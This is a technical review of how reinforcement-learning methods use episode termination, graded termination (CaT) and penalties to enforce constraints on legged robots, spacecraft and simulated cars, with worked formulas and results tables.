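The recurrent network is meant to solve a problem that termination creates. When every contact with lava ends the episode, an untrained agent rarely gets far from its starting point, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In their plots of a random agent in a small maze, the agent spread over much of the map when it could cross the lava, but stayed near the centre when the lava ended the episode. The agent then has little or no data from the rest of the maze, so its neural network has to extrapolate there from what it has learned near the start.

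Their solution treats each starting state as a separate task. Researchers already used recurrent networks to transfer skills between tasks, and Sun and colleagues expected these networks to help an agent apply what it learned near the start to unfamiliar parts of the maze. The agent is given its exact coordinates and does not need to remember the past, so they attribute the improvement to better generalisation rather than memory.

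To test this, they compared a maze where every episode started in the centre with one where episodes could start anywhere. Context TD3 did much better than plain TD3 when the start was fixed. This fits their explanation, since random starts would already have given the agent data from the whole maze. In a simulator, a designer can often choose the starting states, which may be simpler than using a recurrent network.

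Each added constraint gives an episode another way to end early. The method failed on a four-legged robot that had to satisfy many constraints at once, as the next section describes.

Sun and colleagues also say that their method solves the problem of agents breaking constraints during training, but termination only stops an agent from causing further cost after it has broken the budget. The agent has to touch lava to discover that it ends the episode, and then it starts again. If it touches lava every five steps at first, it will make 200 contacts in the first 1,000 steps. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot each one could cause damage.

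### Setting the budget to zero

In tasks that allowed some cost, Sun and colleagues usually ended the episode at the first cost, as though the budget were zero. They tested this on three tasks:

- PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards with a budget of 25;
- CarGoal1, in which a car does the same with a budget of 50;
- PointGather, in which a simple robot collects apples and avoids bombs with a budget of 0.1, or one bomb every ten episodes on average.

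Context TD3 had the best final combination of high reward and low cost in all three. In PointGather, the conversion leads to a zero budget anyway, because each bomb costs 1 and the first one always exceeds the budget of 0.1. The original task allows a bomb in one episode out of ten, but an ET-MDP can't represent this.

For the car, they also trained a version with the real budget of 50, in which the agent observed its remaining budget and time. The zero-budget version had a lower cost, as expected, but it earned more reward too. Any policy that never incurs a cost also satisfies a budget of 50, so a smaller budget can't raise the best possible return. The improvement must have come from easier learning, perhaps because the agent didn't have to learn how to act at every level of remaining budget.

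In all three tasks, a more negative r_e made the agents more cautious, with lower costs and slightly lower rewards. The proof implies that lowering r_e makes no difference once it is low enough, but only for the best policy in a deterministic task. These tasks involve randomness, and a trained agent only approximates the best policy. In practice, r_e therefore also adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost, even though the budget was supposed to settle it.

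A zero budget fails when the agent has to incur some cost to do its task. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts inside a closed rectangle of costly ground and has a budget of 1, which is enough to cross the boundary once and reach a goal outside. If the budget is cut to zero, every episode ends at the boundary, so the agent never learns what to do on the other side. They say such tasks need the version that tracks accumulated cost. They hadn't met this problem in the standard benchmarks, but it could arise in practice, for example when a delivery robot has to cross one busy road.

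### When an outside party ends the episode

In an ET-MDP, the designer specifies the costs and the budget, but sometimes only the person who stops the agent knows what counts as a cost. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car might tolerate a few sudden lane changes and then take the wheel without explaining which manoeuvre was too much.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation as a Termination MDP. Each action in each state has a hidden cost, and the costs add up to a total B. On every step, the outside party ends the episode with probability

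ρ(B − β) = 1 / (1 + e^−(B − β)),

where β is a constant that represents the observer's patience. After the ending, the agent receives no more reward. A cost can also be negative, which allows good behaviour to make up for earlier mistakes.

In their experiments, β was 6, which gives these probabilities:

| Accumulated cost | Chance that the episode ends on this step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
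| 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 95% |

An agent has about a 7% chance of being stopped within 30 steps if its accumulated cost stays at 0, and about a 77% chance if it stays at 3.

The agent sees only when episodes end, so it must infer the costs. Each step on which the observer lets it continue also provides information, since a high total cost would probably have ended the episode. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore label each recent stretch of behaviour according to whether the episode ended there. They train a neural network to assign a cost to each state and action so that the sum of the costs, put through the formula above, predicts the labels. For a task with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. Learning is harder when endings are almost certain or almost impossible, because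 one more mistake then barely changes the probability of an ending.

Their practical algorithm, TermPG, adds the estimated total to the state, much as an ET-MDP adds B, and replaces the fixed discount factor with the estimated chance that the episode will continue. With β at 6, that chance is 0.9975 when the total is 0 and 0.5 when the total is 6, so an agent that is likely to be stopped soon gives little weight to later rewards.

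TermPG trains three cost networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. When the networks disagree about an action, the agent therefore treats it as fairly harmless and tries it, which produces the data needed to correct the estimate.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the algorithm in a five-lane driving game where the agent earned reward for overtaking other cars. In one version, each coin the agent collected had a hidden cost of 1. In the other, a model of human judgement determined when episodes ended. To build it, five people watched recordings of agents of varying skill and stopped the recordings when the driving became uncomfortable, for example when a car kept changing lanes for no apparent reason. The researchers used these 512 stops to train the model to predict when a person would end the episode.

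These are the average rewards over five training runs, not counting any penalties:

| Method | Coins | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy gradient with a recurrent network | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Policy gradient with a fixed penalty for ending | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG with a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

With the human model, a fixed penalty did almost as well as basic TermPG, and the gap of 0.9 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. TermPG had a clear advantage only when the agent also received a penalty for its estimated cost on every step, and this penalty lowered its reward in the version with coins. In four small arcade games, extra penalties helped in some cases and hurt in others, so a designer would have to test them on each task.

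The recurrent network gave little or no benefit here, although it could in principle have tracked past mistakes. An explicit estimate of the hidden costs was more useful than a general memory. The changing discount factor also mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a constant 0.99, the reward fell from 8.7 to 6.9 with coins and from 8.3 to 5.9 with the human model.

The coin experiments favour TermPG because their episodes ended according to the exact formula that the algorithm assumes. The human model is a harder test, but no person watched the agent while it trained. The model was based on people's judgements of recordings of other agents, so it may be unreliable for driving styles that those agents never showed. A real passenger might also become less patient over time, or object to something the model never learned to recognise.

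## Making termination proportional to the violation

In the driving game, the modelled observer became more likely to stop the agent as the agent's mistakes added up. A designer can build a similar gradation into training, so that larger violations remove more of the agent's future reward. This graded termination suits limits such as motor torque, where exceeding the limit by 1% does much less harm than exceeding it by 50%.

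In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) developed a version of proportional termination for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. They wanted it to respect more than 60 limits at once, including limits on joint torques and speeds, the force on each foot and the tilt of the body. An ET-MDP with a zero budget removes all future reward at the first violation, however small, and an untrained robot with 60 limits is nearly always breaking at least one.

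### From a violation to a probability

For each limit i, let cᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds it on the current step, or zero if it doesn't. CaT turns these amounts into a single termination probability δ, which is the largest value, over all the limits, of

pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1).

The designer sets pᵢ, the highest termination probability that violating limit i can produce. The algorithm sets the scale mᵢ during training. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.6 newton-metres (Nm), mᵢ is 3 Nm and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/3 = 0.05.

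The agent maximises the average of

(1 − δ₁)r₁ + γ(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)r₂ + γ²(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)r₃ + …

In effect, the discount factor on each step becomes γ(1 − δ) instead of γ. With a reward of +1 per step and γ = 0.99, a robot that never violates a limit has a return of 100. If it exceeds the torque limit by 0.6 Nm on every step, its return falls to 0.95/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16. Other values of δ give these returns:

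| δ | Violation on one step only | Violation on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing a violation therefore increases the return, even if some violation remains. A robot that cuts its constant excess torque from 0.6 to 0.3 Nm raises its return from 16 to 28. If any violation removed all reward, both torques would give a return of 0, so the reward would not favor the lower one.

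The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the worst violation in each batch of training data:

mᵢ ← τmᵢ + (1 − τ) × (largest cᵢ in the latest batch),

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by mᵢ removes the units, so the algorithm can compare a torque with a tilt. It also keeps up the pressure as the robot improves. If the robot halves all its violations, the scale gradually halves too, and an excess of 0.3 Nm again gives δ = 0.05. The drawback is that a single bad step can raise the scale for a whole batch. In these experiments, a batch held 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or 98,304 steps. Chane-Sane and colleagues found training slightly less stable when they used each batch's maximum without averaging.

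Since δ depends only on the worst violation, 60 small violations don't add up to near-certain termination, and the designer can add another limit without retuning the rest. But if a torque violation already gives δ = 0.2, the robot can also let its feet slip without raising δ, as long as the slipping alone would give no more than 0.2.

### Two changed lines of code

Chane-Sane and colleagues built CaT on PPO. After PPO has collected a batch of data, the program calculates δ for every step and makes two changes before the usual update:

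- it multiplies each reward by 1 − δ;
- it stores δ in place of the termination flag.

One sentence in the paper describes multiplying the rewards by δ, but the algorithm and the objective both use 1 − δ.

With these changes, the one-step target from the start of this report becomes

y = (1 − δ)r + γ(1 − δ)V(s′).

This is the ordinary target when δ = 0 and zero when δ = 1. With δ = 1, the robot loses even the reward for the step on which it broke the limit, whereas ordinary early termination would let it keep that reward.

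The simulation keeps running after a violation. The agent maximises an average, so the program can multiply future rewards by 1 − δ instead of randomly ending the episode with probability δ, because both give the same average. Chane-Sane and colleagues only had to modify their PPO software slightly so that the termination flag, which usually has to be 0 or 1, could be a fraction.

CaT therefore removes future reward but keeps the states that follow a violation in the training data. A robot that overloads its knee keeps walking, and the algorithm learns from what happens next, including any recovery. Data from those states also inform the estimate V(s′) in the target, which would otherwise be a guess.

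### Why rewards must not be negative

Multiplying a return by 1 − δ moves it towards zero, which lowers it only if it is positive. If the reward is −1 per step, a robot that stays within every limit has a return of −100. One that exceeds its torque limit by 0.6 Nm on every step has a return of −16, so the robot would learn to overload its motors.

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and note that a designer can meet this condition for any reward with a lower bound. Adding a constant would work, but it would also increase the penalty for a violation relative to the task, much as a survival bonus increases the penalty for a fall.

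The problem often arises with penalties for effort. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025) uses CaT to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back. It replaces the usual penalty for power consumption with a positive reward for saving power, e^(−P/μ), where P measures power and μ is a constant. The reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as consumption rises.

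A follow-up, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), extends this to every term in the reward. It argues that a penalty shrinks exactly when the robot breaks a limit. For example, power consumption rises with torque, so a robot that exceeds its torque limit would also be penalized less for the power it wastes.

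The sign of the total reward matters more than the sign of each term. Suppose the task reward is 1 and the power penalty is 0.4, for a total of 0.6. A violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the penalty to 0.3, but it also lowers the total to 0.45. If the penalty is 1.4, the same violation raises the total from −0.4 to −0.3, so the robot benefits from it. Making every term positive guarantees that the total is never negative, but a violation still weakens the incentive to save power, because 1 − δ also shrinks the reward for saving it.

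### Hard and soft limits

The maximum termination probability pᵢ determines how much the robot can explore beyond a limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ = 1 for hard limits, which covered collisions of the body or knees and excessive force on the feet. All other limits were soft, and their pᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. This let the robot break soft limits while it was learning to walk, but made termination more likely if it broke them later.

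Even when pᵢ is 1, a small violation may remove only part of the later reward, because the formula divides the violation by the scale. If a foot hits the ground with 10 newtons more force than its limit and the scale is 100 newtons, δ is 0.1. Under the formula, a violation removes all later reward only when it is at least as large as the scale, or when the condition has just two outcomes, such as contact or no contact. The 2026 lunar paper, however, describes any violation of a hard limit as removing all later reward.

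In simulation, Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12 to follow speed commands on flat ground. They compared CaT with N-P3O, their own version of an existing method that adds penalties for constraint violations to PPO. They also tested two harsher forms of termination. The results are averages over four training runs:

| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
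| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with every limit hard | 0 | – |
| All reward removed at any violation, as in an ET-MDP | 0 | – |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the ET-MDP rule failed because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Every return is then zero, so no action looks better than another. They say the version with only hard limits failed because it enforced them too strictly to allow exploration.

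The simulation kept running after violations in these versions too, so the robot still visited states beyond the limits. The failure must therefore have come from the loss of reward and not from a lack of data. Most comparisons of early termination can't separate these two causes. But the experiment tested only the ET-MDP's termination rule, without the recurrent network that Sun and colleagues recommend using with it.

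The comparison with N-P3O is less clear-cut because N-P3O struggled to learn until Chane-Sane and colleagues turned its limits on foot timing and the number of feet on the ground into rewards. They also suspect that CaT learns faster, in which case training for more than their 2,000 rounds might narrow the gap.

In *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025), CaT and PPO-Lagrangian both failed to teach a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs to stand up, while two Lagrangian methods built on off-policy learners succeeded. All the methods learned from one simulated robot instead of thousands, which favours off-policy learners because they reuse old experience. The task may also have suited CaT poorly, because the robot's pose mattered only on the last step, when there is no future reward left to remove.

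### Obstacles on the real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues then trained policies for rough ground and ran them on a real Solo-12, using motion-capture cameras to map the terrain around it. The course had stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. They tested three versions of the method, including one that rewarded the robot for following its speed commands and another that treated a speed error of more than 0.2 metres per second as a violation.

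Both of these enforced limits on style, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. The remaining version enforced them everywhere. Each success rate covers 40 attempts, ten by each of four trained policies:

| | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint | Style limits always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs from the front | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
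| Platform | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Time over the torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The robots with speed as a reward often did not walk over the stairs sideways, where the terrain map covered less of the ground ahead. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the robots with speed as a constraint tried unsafe movements more readily in order to meet it. The formula supports this. When speed is a reward, a robot that stands still loses some reward now but does not risk the rest. When speed is a constraint, standing still is itself a violation, so the robot has no safe alternative to walking. The robots with speed as a constraint succeeded more often, but they exceeded their torque limit more than three times as much.

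Extra constraints can make a robot less safe. A robot has to tilt its body to climb onto a platform, but the style limits require it to keep its body level. The policies with these limits always on succeeded least often and had the most torque violations.

### Gentler footsteps

Later researchers have applied CaT to other robots with small changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses CaT with non-negative rewards to train Bolt, a two-legged robot whose feet are single points, and transfers the policy directly from simulation to the real robot.

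In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) combined CaT with imitation. They trained one policy to reproduce a library of movements, then a higher-level policy to choose among them so that the robot could walk to a target and touch it. The recorded movements did not limit how hard a foot could hit the ground, so the researchers added a limit with CaT. The maximum termination probability started at 0, which let the robot learn the movements without interference. Late in training it rose to 0.1 for H1, a simulated humanoid, and 0.2 for Solo-12.

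These are the simulation results with their basic imitation method, for the best of five training runs:

| Robot and movements | Time over the force limit, without → with CaT | Reaching error, without → with CaT |
|---|---|---|
| H1, computer-generated | 0.72% → 0.02% | 14.4 → 11.5 cm |
| Solo-12, computer-generated | 0.66% → 0.04% | 3.5 → 3.5 cm |
| Solo-12, from recordings of dogs | 1.70% → 0.14% | 20.0 → 26.6 cm |

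CaT greatly reduced the time over the force limit in every case, but its effect on accuracy varied. When Stępień and colleagues added CaT to another imitation method, H1's error rose from 7.5 to 10.2 cm. They applied the limit only while training the lower-level policy, but the movements the higher-level policy chose still mostly stayed within it.

On the real Solo-12, the basic policy without CaT jumped as it reached the target, and such movements were likely to trip a fault in the motor electronics that shut the robot down. Policies with CaT moved more gently. None of the policies trained on dog movements could keep its balance on the real robot, with or without CaT. Stępień and colleagues suspect that this was caused by the dogs' narrow gait and errors in the simulation, neither of which a limit on foot force would fix.

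### Why some violations remain

Under CaT, a small violation lowers the return only slightly, so even the best policy may still commit some. In the torque example, an excess of 0.03 Nm gives δ = 0.0025. If the robot's return is 100, one such step lowers it by 0.25. When the extra torque raises the return by more than that, for instance by getting the robot to its goal sooner, the best policy uses it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make the same point in their 2026 lunar paper and describe soft limits as strong preferences with no guarantee.

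Their two lunar studies illustrate how much the remaining violations depend on the task. Both simulated the same four-legged robot in one-sixth of Earth's gravity, which had to bring the end of its arm to a given position and angle. Both set a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second for the robot's body and a maximum termination probability of 0.25.

The robot exceeded this speed 0.08% of the time in the 2025 study and 11.58% of the time in the 2026 study. Targets were within 1.2 metres of the robot in the first study but could be 2.5 metres ahead in the second, where an episode lasted ten seconds. A robot that keeps to 0.25 metres per second needs all ten seconds to cover 2.5 metres. The rewards and terrain also changed between the studies, so the longer distance may not explain the whole increase. Still, a designer can't predict the final violation rate from the maximum probability alone.

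The 2026 study also measured what the soft limits achieved, by training another policy with only the hard ones:

| Soft limit | Time over the limit, full set | Time over the limit, hard limits only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from their normal angles | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Feet slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

CaT almost eliminated the torque violations, which the robot apparently didn't need for the task, but only halved the speed violations. The robot trained with the full set of constraints broke no hard limit in 5,000 episodes. Because the simulation continues after a violation, these figures cover complete episodes, unlike the OmniSafe results, where termination itself kept the recorded cost down.

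Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages don't show how far the robot exceeded each limit. If a motor fails at 40 Nm, a designer might set the training limit at 35 Nm so that the small violations CaT tolerates don't damage it.

Frequent small violations can also make a distant goal look less valuable. If a spacecraft has δ = 0.05 on each of the 50 steps before it docks, CaT multiplies the reward for docking by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, on top of the usual discounting. *SCoCaT* (2026) trains spacecraft to dock using a separate success signal that CaT doesn't reduce. At each step, the program checks whether the spacecraft is within the permitted position and angle for docking. It then makes two estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected. The reward estimate includes CaT's terminations, while the success estimate counts only the normal ends of episodes,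 such as time limits.

### One scale for several phases

CaT keeps a single scale for each limit, which can cause trouble when a task has several phases. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a single policy to control a simulated spacecraft through the whole task of catching space debris. The spacecraft has to approach a tumbling object, press an arm against each of two opposite sides, and stop the object from rotating.

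The body of the spacecraft should drift no faster than 0.01 metres per second while the arms are pressing, but it approaches at about 0.1. If the strict limit applied throughout, every approach would exceed it by 0.09, and the scale would settle near that value. A drift of 0.01 over the limit during the capture would then give

δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the limit exerts almost no pressure during the capture. That conclusion is too strong if the drift persists. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of +1 per step, a constant δ of 0.03 lowers the return from 200 to about 28. But the pressure is still much weaker than the designer intended, and a brief drift that ruins the grip would reduce the spacecraft's return by only 3%.

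They split the limit in two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a strict limit of 0.01 applies only while an arm is touching the object. The strict limit is never violated during the approach, so its scale reflects only what happens during contact. The same drift now gives a δ of about 0.5, 18 times its earlier value. A factor of nine comes from the new scale, and the rest comes from doubling the maximum probability to 0.5.

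The contact signal has to be binary. If it rose smoothly as the spacecraft came closer, small violations during the approach would again affect the scale.

They also applied the limits on the object's motion only during contact. The object is already tumbling when an episode begins, and the spacecraft can't change that until it touches the object. If these limits applied from the start, CaT would reduce the reward on every step of the approach, however well the spacecraft flew.

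The finished policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. The spacecraft exceeded its strict limit on drift in 1.4% of steps and its strict limit on rotation in 3.0%, and its body never collided with the object. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues instead used a single constraint whose limit switched from loose to strict on contact, only 23.8% of trials succeeded. That version completed every approach and nearly always kept its grip, but it left too much motion at the end.

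This is good evidence for splitting the constraint but weaker evidence for their explanation. The single constraint already used the loose limit during the approach, so a spacecraft moving at 0.1 metres per second would exceed it by only 0.02 instead of 0.09. The approach should therefore have inflated the scale much less than in their worked example. Violations at contact could also have raised the scale, but they would affect the split version too. A designer who suspects this problem can record each scale during training and the values of δ it produces in each phase.

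## Choosing between termination, a penalty and an explicit cost constraint

Even a well-tuned termination rule can be the wrong way to enforce a limit. A designer can also let the episode run and charge a penalty for each violation, or set a cost budget and let the algorithm find a penalty that meets it. Five questions narrow the choice:

| Question | Answer | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Is any violation acceptable in the finished system? | No | A safety layer that overrides dangerous actions, whatever rule the designer uses in training |
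| Must the agent act well after a violation? | Yes | A penalty or a cost, with the episode continuing |
| | No | Termination |
| What does the limit apply to? | Each step | Termination at the first violation, or graded termination if small violations do little harm |
| | The total for each episode | Termination when the budget runs out, with the remaining budget visible to the agent |
| | The average over many episodes | A cost constraint |
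| Can the starting policy avoid violations? | No | Graded termination, a penalty, or a limit that tightens during training |
| Does the designer have to meet a stated cost level? | Yes | A cost constraint |
| | No | A penalty, if the designer can price a violation in units of reward |

The same robot can need different rules for different limits. For example, a fall the robot can't recover from might end the episode, while a cost budget limits how often its joints move too fast.

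### What a simulated car does after a crash

Designers of driving simulations disagree about what should follow a collision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Counting the papers in its tables gives 72 that penalise collisions and 58 that end the episode when one occurs. Of these, 47 do both, 25 only penalise, and 11 only end the episode. The review's list of endings gives only examples, so some of the 25 may also end the episode.

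In the papers that both end the episode on a collision and give an explicit penalty, termination adds an implicit penalty, so the total penalty for a collision may be larger than the one in the reward function.

Researchers also disagree about how soon smaller errors should end an episode. *InDRiVE* (2025) ends the episode the first time the car crosses a lane marking. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) ends it immediately after a collision, but otherwise waits until the car has spent one second off the road or three seconds in the wrong lane. At 20 steps per second, a car in the wrong lane has 60 steps to steer back, and the algorithm can learn from them. The *InDRiVE* rule ends the episode before the car can practise that correction.

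In *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016), a simulated racing car learned its track fastest when neither leaving the track nor getting stuck ended the episode, and slowest when both did. Without these terminations, the car could complete a lap in its first episode and so see the whole track. Walkers, in contrast, learned faster when a fall ended the episode. The results probably differ because a car that leaves the track can often drive back onto it.

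If several failures end the episode, the worse ones also need larger penalties. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) sets the penalty for a collision at 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, and the penalty for drifting more than 3.5 metres sideways at between 20 and 25. The penalty for hitting an obstacle at 10 metres per second is therefore 11, which is less than the penalty of at least 20 for swerving out of the lane to avoid it.

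Three recent systems use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive many cars in the same traffic and learn from all of them. Each system treats a crashed car differently.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained cars on recorded traffic scenes lasting nine seconds. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 each time it hits another car or leaves the road, and keeps driving afterwards. Their simulator can also stop a crashed car or remove it, and they explain the drawbacks of all three options.

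If cars keep driving after a collision, they encounter a wide range of situations, many of them useless. An untrained car also hits things much more often than it reaches its goal, so its value estimates can become too low. It then learns to avoid accelerating and may stay where it is. With the discount factor of 0.99 used by Cornelisse and colleagues, a goal 50 steps away is worth 0.61, which is less than the 0.75 penalty for an immediate collision. They advise making the policy vary its actions enough to reach some goals early in training.

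If crashed cars are removed, they need no explicit penalty, because a car can reach its goal only by avoiding a crash. Its value estimates can't become too pessimistic, since no reward is negative. However, most untrained cars disappear within ten steps, so they rarely experience the later part of an episode, and the simulator has to reset constantly. Under the preference rule, a car that can't reach its goal also loses nothing by crashing into another car.

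Stopping a crashed car is closest to what happens on a real road, but the other cars then have to learn to drive around it.

The cars that drove on after collisions became fairly reliable. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. They crashed about once every 30 minutes, which is still far worse than human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues give reasons for and against the three options but don't compare their test scores, so these results show that driving on can work without showing that it works better than the other two.

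*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) stops a car in place when it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. The car still receives observations and becomes an obstacle for the other agents. It can no longer reach its goal, so it loses about as much future reward as it would if its episode ended.

When an agent is halted, it matters whether a penalty applies once or on every step. Rowe and colleagues draw the weight of the off-road penalty from a range of 0 to 3. At a weight of 3, a car halted off the road for 100 steps would lose about 190 in discounted return (γ = 0.99) if the penalty applied on every step.

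In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) let some cars continue after a collision and end the episode for others. They give each car a random collision weight C between 0 and 1, which the policy can observe. A collision at v metres per second brings a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), and it ends the car's episode only if C is at least 0.5. Their reason for ending episodes is that a real drive ends after a collision, with no further reward to collect.

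Under this rule, the reward a car loses by crashing jumps at C = 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a car with C = 0.49 loses 0.98 and keeps driving. A car with C = 0.5 loses 1.00, plus 0.25 for each waypoint it has not yet reached. With four waypoints left, its total loss before discounting is 2.00.

The jump may be useful because Sisask and colleagues want the traffic to include drivers who largely ignore collisions. If every collision ended the episode, even a car with a weight of zero would have a reason to avoid collisions, and the reckless drivers would become more careful.

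For testing, they set the weights to their maximum values, so the policy drove as it had learned to when a collision would end the episode. Across three CARLA benchmarks, one of their two models had 15 collisions with other vehicles and one with a pedestrian. In three of the 15, another car hit its car from behind. They describe this record as broadly similar to that of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that scored much higher overall.

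Red lights were a bigger problem. The researchers examined 110 red-light violations and estimated that 16% came from cars exploiting a gap in the training rule. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. Ending the episode or adding a cost budget would not have prevented these crossings, because the test for a violation did not detect them.

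The three self-play systems use different maps, rewards and networks, so their scores can't show which treatment of crashes is best. Finding out requires training the same learner under different rules.

### Counting the time a crash costs

Honda and colleagues made such a comparison with their small racing cars. A learned policy drives until the car hits a wall. A fixed, hand-designed controller then backs the car away, and the learned policy takes over again. The researchers wanted to remove the hidden collision penalty.

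Their method, ReBound, treats the collision and the recovery as one long step. If the recovery takes n steps, the target is

y = r + γⁿ⁺¹V(s′),

where s′ is the state after the recovery. The recovery itself earns no reward. A collision therefore costs an explicit penalty, which grows with the car's speed, plus the time it takes to get going again.

Honda and colleagues compared this with two simpler targets. One treats the collision as the end of the episode. The other treats it like a time limit and keeps γV(s′), as though the recovery took no time. On their simulated indoor track, a recovery took 38 steps on average, or about two seconds. The first row below shows how much later reward each target includes at γ = 0.99, assuming that driving on afterwards is worth 26, roughly the value they measured far from any collision. The other rows give average returns over five training runs and,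 in brackets, the share of test drives that ended in a collision.

| | Collision as an ending | Collision as a time limit | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reward counted | 0 | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Indoor track | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| Moscow Raceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

The time-limit version drove too aggressively and crashed in every test, because a collision cost it nothing beyond the explicit penalty.

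ReBound also penalizes a collision less than termination does, yet its cars crashed less. Honda and colleagues attribute this to how well a neural network can represent each target. When a collision ends the episode, the target falls to almost zero just before the wall. The network smoothed out this sharp drop, so its estimates were least accurate where accuracy matters most in racing. ReBound's target falls by only about a third, and the network fit it more closely.

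ReBound combines the new target with reward centring, and it needed both to produce these results. Without centring, the new target scored slightly worse than ordinary termination on two courses and much worse on the third. Adding centring to ordinary termination also lowered its score.

The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. With soft actor-critic instead of the original learner, ReBound raised the average return on two courses but lowered it on Oschersleben from 256.5 to 186.8. The 256.5 achieved without ReBound is better than any result for that course in the table.

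On a real track, the car trained with ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second and a return of 68, against 1.4 metres per second and a return of 4 with ordinary termination. Honda and colleagues trained each version only once, and ReBound's return varied widely between test drives.

How well ordinary termination approximates a failure depends mainly on the recovery time relative to the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a 10-step recovery loses about 10% of the later reward, a 100-step recovery loses 63%, and a 300-step recovery loses 95%. Termination loses all of it, so it is a good approximation for a crash that takes 300 steps to clear but a poor one for a bump that takes 10.

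A trained network may not learn these differences accurately. When Honda and colleagues varied the recovery time, ReBound's estimates kept 80% of the later value after 30 steps and 31% after 640. The correct figures are about 74% and 0.2%, so the network greatly underestimated how much long recoveries reduce the later value. The method also assumes that the car can always recover. Any crash that destroys the car should still end the episode.

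A designer may also want to end an episode just to save computing time when a car is stuck. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ends the episode when a car has hit something and moved no more than a metre in 100 steps. It marks the last state as non-terminal, so the target keeps its γV(s′) term. This avoids imposing the full hidden penalty, but the result depends on how well the network estimates the value of being stuck.

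### The case for an explicit constraint

The right size for a collision penalty is debatable, but a motor usually comes with a specified maximum speed and torque. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should use such limits directly as constraints. The rewards used to train legged robot controllers often have ten or more terms, and tuning their weights can take months, partly because a weight has no physical meaning.

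Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, which encourage the robot to follow speed commands, use little torque and move smoothly. They turned the other requirements into more than ten constraints. A program can read many of the limits from the robot's description file. They trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot this way, and needed to adjust only one reward weight.

Some of their constraints limit how often an event happens, such as the body touching the ground. Others limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast the feet slide. A robot can't avoid all sliding on slippery ground, so banning it there would make little sense. The limits on events are also averages over time steps. A 1% limit on body contact allows ten steps of contact in a 1,000-step episode, so it can't enforce a rule that contact must never happen.

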